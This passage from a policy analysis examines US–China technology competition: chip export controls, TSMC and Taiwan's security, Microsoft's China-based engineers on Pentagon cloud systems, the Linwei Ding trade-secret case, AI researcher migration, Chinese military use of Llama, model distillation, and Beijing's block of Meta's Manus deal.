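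China was trying to make its own chips well before 2022. It set up a national fund for the industry in 2014 and added a third round of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in 2024. Chinese AI developers still preferred Nvidia because its chips were better and their software already ran on them, and subsidies alone had not changed that. American export controls gave them a reason to buy Chinese chips. The controls protected Chinese chipmakers from American competition, much as a Chinese tariff would have. James thinks the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia to win the market back.

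The main obstacle left is that Chinese factories can't buy ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. Without these machines, they make fewer good chips at greater cost. The MATCH Act would make it harder for them to buy and maintain the older machines they still use.

### Did hostility cut the trade, or the reverse?

Copeland's theory predicts that a state that expects to lose its trade will become more aggressive. The chip trade is a good test because expectations about it have changed so often. But in 2022 the rivalry came before the loss of trade. Chinese companies were buying Nvidia's best chips freely until Washington stopped them for military reasons, and by then the two governments were already at odds over Taiwan.

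After the American controls took effect, China retaliated with export controls of its own. In 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, one day after Washington announced new chip controls. In October 2025 it imposed wide restrictions on rare earths, after an American rule extended a trade blacklist to subsidiaries. When Congress first moved to add the chip bills to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Each side's measures gave the other reason to expect worse, as Copeland describes for Japan and its trading partners in the 1930s.

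There is little sign of this in China's military behaviour. Its official defence budget grew by 7.1 per cent in 2022 and by 7.2 per cent in each of the next three years, so the controls produced no visible jump. Better trade prospects did not ease tensions either. In late December 2025, three weeks after Trump offered the H200, China held large exercises around Taiwan. They followed an American arms sale to the island and a dispute with Japan, and had no obvious connection to chips.

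The prospect of losing rare earths made the American government more accommodating, at least for a time. The tightening of November 2026 was a reaction to a suspected spy, and it came when Beijing was already holding most of the chips back. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said on 12 November that Congress was increasingly agreed on limiting exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

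Here, hostility reduced trade, and the expectation of further cuts led to economic retaliation and spending on domestic chips. This only partly contradicts Copeland's theory. The AI chips that Washington restricts are a small part of China's trade, and China's leaders can reasonably hope to make good ones themselves, so they have no reason yet to expect a permanent decline. If the MATCH Act worked so well that China could neither buy advanced chips nor build the factories to make them, its position would be closer to that of Japan in 1941, which could not make its own oil. By Copeland's reasoning, the ban on chipmaking machines is therefore more dangerous than the ban on chips.

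Nvidia did change US policy. The administration reversed itself on the H20 and then approved the H200 after Huang's lobbying, a clearer effect than Google's staff or Anthropic had. This also goes against Dafoe's expectation that security would override commerce as AI became militarily useful. Nvidia had helped to keep a similar chip bill out of the defence package in 2025, and Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, told Huang that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against it. In September 2026 Nvidia and AMD were trying to do the same again, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

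It is doubtful that this counts as restraint. Nvidia made the US government less willing to wage economic war on China, but it did so to sell China a product with military uses. At the hearing, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having raised profits for years by putting national security at risk (transcript in Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking*). A purely national chipmaker with no Chinese customers would have had no reason to lobby for the sales.

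### TSMC as a shield

Among the companies in these cases, TSMC is the best candidate for one that prevents a war. It makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, and in 2024 it earned about 70 per cent of its revenue from customers in North America and 11 per cent from customers in China. The journalist Craig Addison called this kind of dependence Taiwan's "silicon shield" in a 2001 book, and Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used the phrase in 2021. The idea is that China would hesitate to attack because a war would stop the supply of chips that its own industry uses, and that the United States would hesitate to abandon the island for the same reason.

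In 2022 the Rhodium Group, an American research firm, studied the economic cost of a blockade. In 2023 Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, gave senators a figure for the loss of TSMC's output alone. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics modelled the cost of both a blockade and such a war.

| Estimate | World loss | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Haines, TSMC stops production | $600 billion to over $1 trillion a year for several years | Counts only the missing chips |
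| Rhodium Group, blockade | More than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk | Taiwan's trade stops; leaves out sanctions and military escalation |
| Bloomberg Economics, blockade | 5 per cent of world output in the first year | Taiwan loses most of its trade; no full-scale war |
| Bloomberg Economics, war | About $10 trillion, or 10 per cent of world output, in the first year | The United States joins in, Taiwan's chip supply stops, and trade between China and the West collapses |

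The estimates measure different things, so they can't be added or averaged. But if Haines's upper figure is about right, the loss of Taiwan's chips accounts for about a tenth of the cost of a full war. In Bloomberg's war scenario, Taiwan's output falls by 40 per cent, China's by 16.7 per cent and America's by 6.7 per cent. Much of China's loss comes from losing its customers in rich countries, which would happen even if Taiwan made no chips. Trade as a whole may well be deterring China, but TSMC contributes less to that deterrence than the phrase "silicon shield" implies.

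### Reasons to doubt the shield

Beijing may value Taiwan more than its chips. The Communist Party has claimed the island since 1949, 38 years before TSMC was founded. In the bargaining model, a prize that is worth enough to one side outweighs almost any amount of lost trade. Mark Liu, a former chairman of TSMC, has said that semiconductors will neither cause nor prevent a Chinese invasion.

An invader could not expect to run the factories. Liu told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make them inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers of materials, software and spare parts in Europe, Japan and the United States. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could also disable the most advanced machines remotely. This fits Brooks's argument about the shrinking benefits of conquest, and it removes one reason to invade. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Broken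 Nest* (2021) that Taiwan threaten to destroy the factories itself. But that threat would deter only a government that wanted the island mainly for its chips, and Taiwan would have to promise to ruin its own economy.

Factories that are so easy to disable could even tempt China to attack them, and American controls have increased that temptation. TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei in 2020. Since November 2024 it has also refused to make advanced AI chips for other Chinese customers, because the US government told it to after investigators found a TSMC chip inside a Huawei product. A Chinese design company had apparently ordered two to three million of these chips and passed them on. Each restriction shifts leverage towards China, because China would lose less if TSMC stopped production, while the United States would lose as much as before.

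A few Chinese writers have drawn a harsher conclusion. In 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist of a state-linked think tank in Beijing, said China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on it like those on Russia. She does not speak for the government, but Copeland worries about this kind of reasoning.

The second part of the shield, American protection, is also uncertain. The United States armed Taiwan for decades before TSMC mattered and has other reasons to keep China from controlling the island, including its location between Japan and the Philippines. But some American politicians think mainly about chips. Vivek Ramaswamy, a Republican presidential candidate in 2023, said he would defend Taiwan only until the United States could make its own semiconductors. Dependence on Taiwan's chips might also make Washington more cautious about fighting, since a battle over the island could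 destroy the factories it was meant to protect.

### New plants in Arizona, and Taiwan's limits

TSMC began mass production in Arizona at the end of 2024 and has promised to invest $165 billion there. It also has a plant in Japan and is building one in Germany. In 2025 it said about 30 per cent of its capacity for its newest processes would eventually be in Arizona. Lutnick has asked for more. He suggested in 2025 that Taiwan and the United States each make half the chips America needs, but Taiwan's government refused.

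TSMC's foreign plants reduce what the United States would lose if China attacked Taiwan. That weakens one American motive for defending the island, which is why many Taiwanese dislike the plants. But the plants also reduce what China could gain by threatening the factories in Taiwan, because an American president with another source of chips can refuse Chinese demands more easily. They make abandonment more likely if Washington defends Taiwan mostly for its chips, and make American support more credible if Washington defends it mostly for other reasons.

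Taiwan has tried to keep its advantage by limiting the technology TSMC may take abroad. Officials said in late 2025 that the company's processes outside Taiwan would have to be two generations behind its best ones at home, up from one under the earlier rule. TSMC already met the stricter standard, since it started mass production of its 2-nanometre process in Taiwan around then and was making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona.

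This protects Taiwan's position in phones better than in AI. Apple uses the newest process for its phones every year, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a version of the older 4-nanometre process. TSMC produced the first Blackwell wafer in Arizona in October 2025, though the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory. The American company Amkor is building a packaging plant near TSMC's Arizona site and expects to start production in 2028.

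## Microsoft: engineers in China on Pentagon systems

Technology can leave a country through a firm's employees as well as its products, and an engineer's knowledge is much harder to control with export licences than a shipment of chips. Engineers may also have access to systems their employer runs for a defence ministry. In July 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft engineers in China had helped maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems for nearly a decade. Pentagon rules let only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents handle the sensitive data on those systems. To get round this, Microsoft had Americans with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", enter the foreign engineers' commands.

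### How the escorts worked

When something needed fixing, an engineer in China filed an online ticket to take on the job. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket and met the engineer on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly described the task, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands, which the escort copied into the Pentagon's system. Microsoft could therefore say that its global workers had no direct access to customers' data or systems.

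The escorts protected the Pentagon only if they could tell a harmful command from a harmless one, and many could not. Insight Global, a staffing company, advertised the job with pay starting at $18 an hour. The ad required a security clearance but listed some technical skills as "nice to have". The company's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China.

Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that if someone disguised a malicious program as a server repair, the escorts "would have no idea", though he thought such a program could disrupt only a limited range of systems. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the scheme, said activity logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. But logs mostly help investigators after the damage is done, and only if somebody suspects a problem.

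The data were unclassified but sensitive. They fell under the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5, which include material that directly supports military operations. ProPublica later found that engineers in China had also worked on less sensitive systems for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments.

### Why Microsoft used engineers in China

Microsoft's cloud engineers worked in India, China and the European Union as well as the United States, and often only the people who had built a service knew how to repair it. Pentagon officials suggested that Microsoft hire American citizens to maintain the government's cloud. Indy Crowley, who handled the discussions for Microsoft, told ProPublica that the extra labour costs would have made moving to the cloud too expensive for the government. Nair said the escorts also let the company "go to market faster".

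If they were right, engineers in China helped the US military get modern computing sooner and more cheaply. But Microsoft's competitors seem to have managed without them. Amazon and Oracle told ProPublica that they used no support staff in China for federal customers, and Google said the people supporting its sensitive government systems met the official citizenship and location requirements. Microsoft took its China-based teams off the Pentagon's cloud within three days of the first report. It would not say who replaced them, and engineers in India and Europe could still do the work. The quick change shows that Microsoft could do without its engineers in China, but it may still have needed foreign staff.

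### What the Pentagon knew

Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement and that the government had approved it. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that the company gave the Pentagon's IT agency in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, the plan says that a screened operator provides "escorted access" when "non-screened personnel" need to work on the system. It doesn't mention China or foreign engineers.

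The agency accepted the plan. An outside assessor had also checked Microsoft's security, but Microsoft hired and paid it, as the government's process allows. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, said he had not known about the escorts. According to ProPublica, an agency spokesman asked more than three dozen colleagues and found none who knew about them.

The Pentagon had received a warning in 2024, however, when Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Pentagon hotline. The IT agency's inspector general interviewed him under oath, then closed the case and passed the complaint to management. The Pentagon acted only after journalists published the story. Two months later, Microsoft also acted against an Israeli intelligence unit only after press coverage.

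### The ban

Hegseth wrote on 18 July that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access Pentagon systems, and Microsoft announced its halt hours later. On 27 August he ended the use of Chinese nationals on the Pentagon's cloud, MeriTalk reported. He also sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust", ordered an outside audit and began investigating whether the engineers had put anything in the code. The letter was a mild penalty. ProPublica notes that the Pentagon could have sent a "cure notice", which can lead to the loss of contracts.

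New Pentagon rules in September were narrower than Hegseth's statement in July. According to ProPublica, they let engineers from "non-adversarial countries" keep working under escort, but the escorts must now understand the technology, and the logs must record each engineer's country of origin and every command.

In December Congress added a ban to the annual defence law that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. ProPublica describes it as a ban on people based in those countries, while GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), an analysis for government contractors, describes it as a ban on citizens of those countries, even under American supervision. If the ban is based on citizenship, it also excludes Chinese citizens who live permanently in the United States, whom the old rule admitted.

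### Exposure without proof of loss

There is good evidence that China had an opportunity to exploit the engineers' access to the Pentagon's cloud, but nobody has shown publicly that an engineer in China stole data or planted anything in it. Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the National Security Agency, told ProPublica that American spies "would love to have had access like that". Chinese law gives officials broad power to collect data, and Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School said that a Chinese citizen or company would find it difficult to refuse a direct request from the security forces.

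The Pentagon said in August 2025 that it had completed a review of how technology companies use foreign personnel, but it did not release the findings. In December it did not answer questions about the audit or the investigation into the code. The defence law required Hegseth to brief Congress on the new controls by 1 June 2026, but no findings from that briefing appear to be public. The lack of any known attack is only slightly reassuring, because the escorts would have had difficulty noticing one.

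Chinese hackers have done a lot of damage without help from Microsoft's engineers in China. In 2023 they broke into Microsoft's email service from outside and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department. A purely national supplier would have spared the Pentagon the risk from engineers in China, but hackers could still have attacked that supplier in the same way.

### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is much better documented, because it led to a trial. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its supercomputing data centres. In May 2022 he began copying internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop. He turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024).

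The files described Google's own AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* puts the total at more than 2,000 pages. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's figure as 1,255 documents, with an estimated 14,000 pages.

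Google took about 19 months to discover this. In December 2023 it noticed a new upload and questioned Ding. He said he wanted evidence of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up called Zhisuan. Investigators then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China. The FBI made its first search on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

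In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of this and threw out the espionage counts on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The evidence of Ding's interest in working with Chinese state bodies came from autumn 2023, months after most of the uploads. The judge wrote that by then Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

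On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, reported as $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) and as $25,000 in *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a Beijing start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan) and three related entities. The sanctions forbid Americans to buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (China Money Network, 2026).

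The case proves a theft, but no public evidence shows that Zhisuan or the Chinese military built anything with the files. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). The files could still do harm, since Ding had told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

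His sales pitch also relied on his own experience. According to The Wire China, he claimed on a slide at the Beijing conference that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform on that scale. The claim was surely exaggerated, but a good engineer who moves to China brings valuable skills even without stealing files. For example, Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025, and nobody accused him of theft.

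Employees have also stolen technology with a more direct military use. Chenguang Gong took designs for sensors that detect nuclear missile launches and help fighter aircraft evade heat-seeking missiles. He received 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Gong worked in California on technology for the US government and had been an American citizen since 2011, so a purely national supplier could have employed him even under a rule that admitted only citizens.

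### Where AI researchers train and work

The most widely used figures on the movement of AI researchers come from MacroPolo, a former research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It traced the careers of people whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019 and 2022. It treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field and used the country of their first degree as a proxy for their country of origin.

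| Leading AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |

In 2022, 38 per cent of the leading researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, and 37 per cent had earned it in the United States. The figures are four years old. They also leave out people who don't publish, and the most secretive laboratories publish less than they used to.

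Most of the Chinese researchers who were already in the United States have stayed. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, tracked 100 of them from MacroPolo's 2019 sample and found 87 still at American universities or companies. China's growing share of the field therefore comes more from people who never left than from people who returned. A 2025 Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek's researchers also found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.

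Beijing, like Washington, now treats the movement of engineers as a possible source of leaks, and it has tried to keep its own at home. The *Wall Street Journal* reported early in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that those who went might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might detain them to use in negotiations. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

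### What would it cost to exclude foreign staff?

If American employers in 2019 had turned away all 100 Chinese researchers in the Carnegie figures, they would have avoided employing the 13 who later left but lost the 87 who stayed. By a rough calculation, this would have been worthwhile only if each person who left harmed the United States about seven times as much as each person who stayed helped it (87 ÷ 13 = 6.7). Exclusion would have done more damage than this ratio suggests, because the 13 did useful work before they left and didn't necessarily go to China. Many of the 87 would probably have worked for Chinese employers if American ones had refused them.

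The classic example is the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the US government took away his security clearance because it suspected him of being a communist and feared losing secrets through him. This drove out one of the country's best engineers. The government let him leave for China in 1955, and he went on to lead the Chinese missile programme.

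Suspicion can drive people away even without a ban. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Their article appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023, after the Justice Department's China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions that ran from 2018 to 2022. Thinking about leaving is much easier than doing it, as Carnegie's 87 suggest. But even the judge in Ding's case said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

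The best argument for exclusion is that a single theft could do more harm than hundreds of ordinary careers do good. An employee who copied the trained parameters of a leading model would give a rival in one day what had taken years of research and a great deal of computing power to produce. Counting departures can't show how likely such a theft is, since Ding was one of those who stayed, until Google caught him.

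However, a company can protect its model parameters by limiting who can access them and checking what those people do, whatever their nationality. Google restricted its chip designs to employees who needed them. Ding was one of those employees, so the restriction didn't stop him, but a prompt check of his uploads might have.

Excluding foreign staff therefore makes sense for some work but not all. The Pentagon's ban removed a serious risk and apparently did little harm, since other people could do the routine maintenance and the engineers in China could keep doing their other work at Microsoft. A similar ban across American AI research would remove more than a third of the leading researchers. On the public evidence, that would weaken the United States far more than the known leaks have, and would help China hire those researchers.

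## How American AI models reach Chinese military users

A rival's armed forces can obtain a company's AI through the company's ordinary business. Some companies publish their models for anyone to download. Others sell access to customers around the world, who can use the models' answers to train their own models. Chinese researchers with military ties have used both routes.

### What Chinese researchers built with Llama

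Meta's Llama models are open-weight, meaning Meta publishes their trained parameters and anyone can run or modify them. Meta released the first version in February 2023 only to approved researchers, but someone leaked it online within about a week. Meta's terms forbade military use.

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that six researchers from three Chinese institutions had adapted Meta's Llama model for possible military use. Two of the institutions belong to the Chinese army's main research body, the Academy of Military Sciences, according to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). The researchers further trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on 100,000 records of military dialogue, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. They called the result ChatBIT and designed it to analyse public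 sources and answer military questions.

Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* describes comparisons in which ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, a Llama model that American academics had adapted. For example, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory when asked about it, and Vicuna did not. These results are weak evidence of ChatBIT's ability, because Vicuna was a small model and already more than a year old, and the test scores mostly measured how closely each answer's wording matched a reference answer. There is no public evidence that Chinese forces have used ChatBIT outside research.

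Two state-owned arms makers tried uses closer to combat. Researchers at AVIC, which builds military aircraft, had Llama 2 choose a general plan for jamming enemy radar in a simulation while a second AI system made rapid adjustments. The combination scored about 25 to 31 per cent higher on the simulation's own measure of success. Researchers at NORINCO, which makes weapons for ground forces, studied whether Llama 2 could direct simulated troops in training exercises.

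Meta replied that this use of Llama was unauthorised and that the model was outdated, according to PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models*. An article in Just Security argued that the use was no threat because many Chinese models were as good or better. That argument was strong by late 2024 but is weaker for 2023, when good open models were scarce and the Chinese company 01.AI reused Llama's architecture for its own model, Yi. By 2026 American developers were also building products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

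This leak had little to do with Meta's foreign business. China blocks Facebook, and the researchers only had to download the model. They could have done the same if a company with customers only in the United States had published it.

### Meta opens Llama to Western armed forces

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta said that American defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. In the announcement, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, said that Scale AI, an American contractor, was adapting Llama to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg described projects that contractors had already started, so Meta had probably been planning the announcement for some time, even though the timing suggests that the report prompted it.

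Meta soon extended the permission to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union, according to *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025).

Meta's ban on military use restrained only users who could expect a lawsuit for breaking it. That included American arms makers but not Chinese military institutes, so the ban held back the United States more than China. Once Meta lifted the ban for Western forces, both sides could build on the same model, much as navies before 1914 could all buy similar armour.

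### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, keeps the best answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve Alibaba's Qwen.

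Distillation, which uses a large model's outputs to train a smaller one, suits an army because the army can run the smaller model on its own computers, without sending secret questions to an American company. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a paper by members of a Chinese military unit, possibly part of the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train small models that summarised computer code almost as well as GPT-3.5 did. GPT-3.5 was old when the paper appeared in 2025, but Chinese journals often take one or two years to publish, so the army's current work may be more advanced.

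### The American advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi K2 and K3, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The companies allegedly hid the distillation by spreading their requests across many accounts, cloud providers and resellers. The agencies believe Beijing tacitly encourages distillation but does not direct it.

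The agencies also wrote that better Chinese models strengthen China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. This is a plausible general argument about what better AI makes possible, but it is not evidence that a particular weapon depends on distillation.

Unlike the Llama leak, distillation exploits the companies' foreign business. A company that sells access in most of the world, often through resellers, can't easily tell who is querying its models. Its models would be harder to distil if it sold only in its own country and checked every customer's identity, though Chinese buyers could still use front men, as Russian buyers did to get Starlink. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies a year before the advisory, but if the agencies are right about Fable 5,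 the ban did not keep Moonshot out.

American officials had already warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to an American official cited by AsiaOne, the Chinese side replied that distillation is a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. American AI companies are in a poor position to complain, since authors and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

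### How much of the narrowing gap does it explain?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since Washington wants to justify restrictions and Chinese developers want credit for their work. Even Cheung, a critic of distillation, calls its role "not decisive".

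The public evidence shows that distillation happened but not how much it helped. According to another article in Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data from OpenAI in 2024. Cheung also cites a test in which researchers led by a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Chinese models to stop giving their usual answers about who made them. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then answered that it was Claude, and DeepSeek's V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. But the internet contains a lot of text that ChatGPT and Claude generated, so a model can learn such answers without distillation.

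The agencies counted billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion would be less than a thousandth of that. This comparison understates the effect, because worked examples of reasoning late in training can improve a model far more per token than ordinary web pages do. But the developer must already have a capable model to train on them, so "one factor among several" is the more convincing description.

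The clearest test would be to cut Chinese developers off completely and see whether the gap widened, but nobody has managed this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, predicted in April 2026 that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### Who supplies AI to the Chinese military?

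The Chinese army can benefit from a commercial model only if someone adapts it for military use. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied who does this work. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the army awarded in 2023 and 2024, and looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership.

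| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Known value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| State-owned companies | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The figure of 410 is an estimate based on the study's averages and the share of contracts with no published price. By that estimate, nontraditional vendors won nearly half of the contracts but only about a quarter of the known value.

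Few of these vendors resemble Google or Microsoft. More than 200 of them had less than $10 million in registered capital, the amount shareholders have committed to invest. The most successful was iFlytek Digital, a speech-recognition company with 20 contracts. Some vendors do sell abroad. The drone maker JOUAV, which won 12 contracts, says it has sold to clients in 40 countries.

CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found that many of the Chinese military's requests for AI had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and were detailed enough to suggest that it wanted bids from commercial companies.

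McFaul and colleagues could count only public notices, so they missed secret contracts, which may be larger and go to different suppliers. They also relied on what companies reported about their ownership, and they think many of the nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or informal ties to the state.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and their duties to the state

In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services. The official said the company appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the Chinese army and its suppliers. Reuters could not verify this, and DeepSeek did not answer its questions.

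Even if the number is right, mentions of DeepSeek in army documents don't show that the company cooperated. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so the army can install them without asking the company. 100 Trust, a private contractor, has won some of the army's largest contracts to install them. Llama's use in Chinese military research likewise doesn't show that Meta helped China.

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that a White House memo accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military with operations against American targets and of giving customer data to the authorities. The accusation concerns Alibaba's services rather than its published models. The newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba said they were false. Alibaba has cloud customers abroad and shares that trade in New York, so it could lose business whether or not the accusation is true.

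Chinese law makes such denials hard to rely on. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. A 2010 law also lets the government requisition civilian resources for national defence. Chinese companies have sometimes resisted official demands. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank. But the government stopped Ant Group's flotation the next year, and since then resistance has looked much more dangerous.

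The American government also compels companies to hand over data, and it threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude. Anthropic could defy the government openly and win in at least one court. A Chinese company in the same position would have little hope of that, so foreign governments have less reason to believe its promise to stay out of military work.

### Beijing's own controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad. But the draft does not cover foreign customers who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology that companies have already published, and offers simpler licences for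 open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft would therefore leave the same routes that American AI took to China mostly open. Chinese companies win foreign users by publishing models and selling cheap access to them, so closing those routes would take away much of their influence abroad.

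Beijing was stricter when an American company tried to buy a developer outright. The start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In summer 2025 it laid off staff in China and became a Singapore company, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion, and China's commerce ministry announced a review on 8 January, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).

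In March, Chinese authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). On 27 April, China's planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of the company in a one-line statement, Crellin reports in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026).

Manus's early investors, including Tencent, planned to buy it back from Meta for $2 billion, and the company considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By September its founders were running it independently again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). Its ownership was still unsettled, and Tencent was in talks that might make it Manus's largest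 shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

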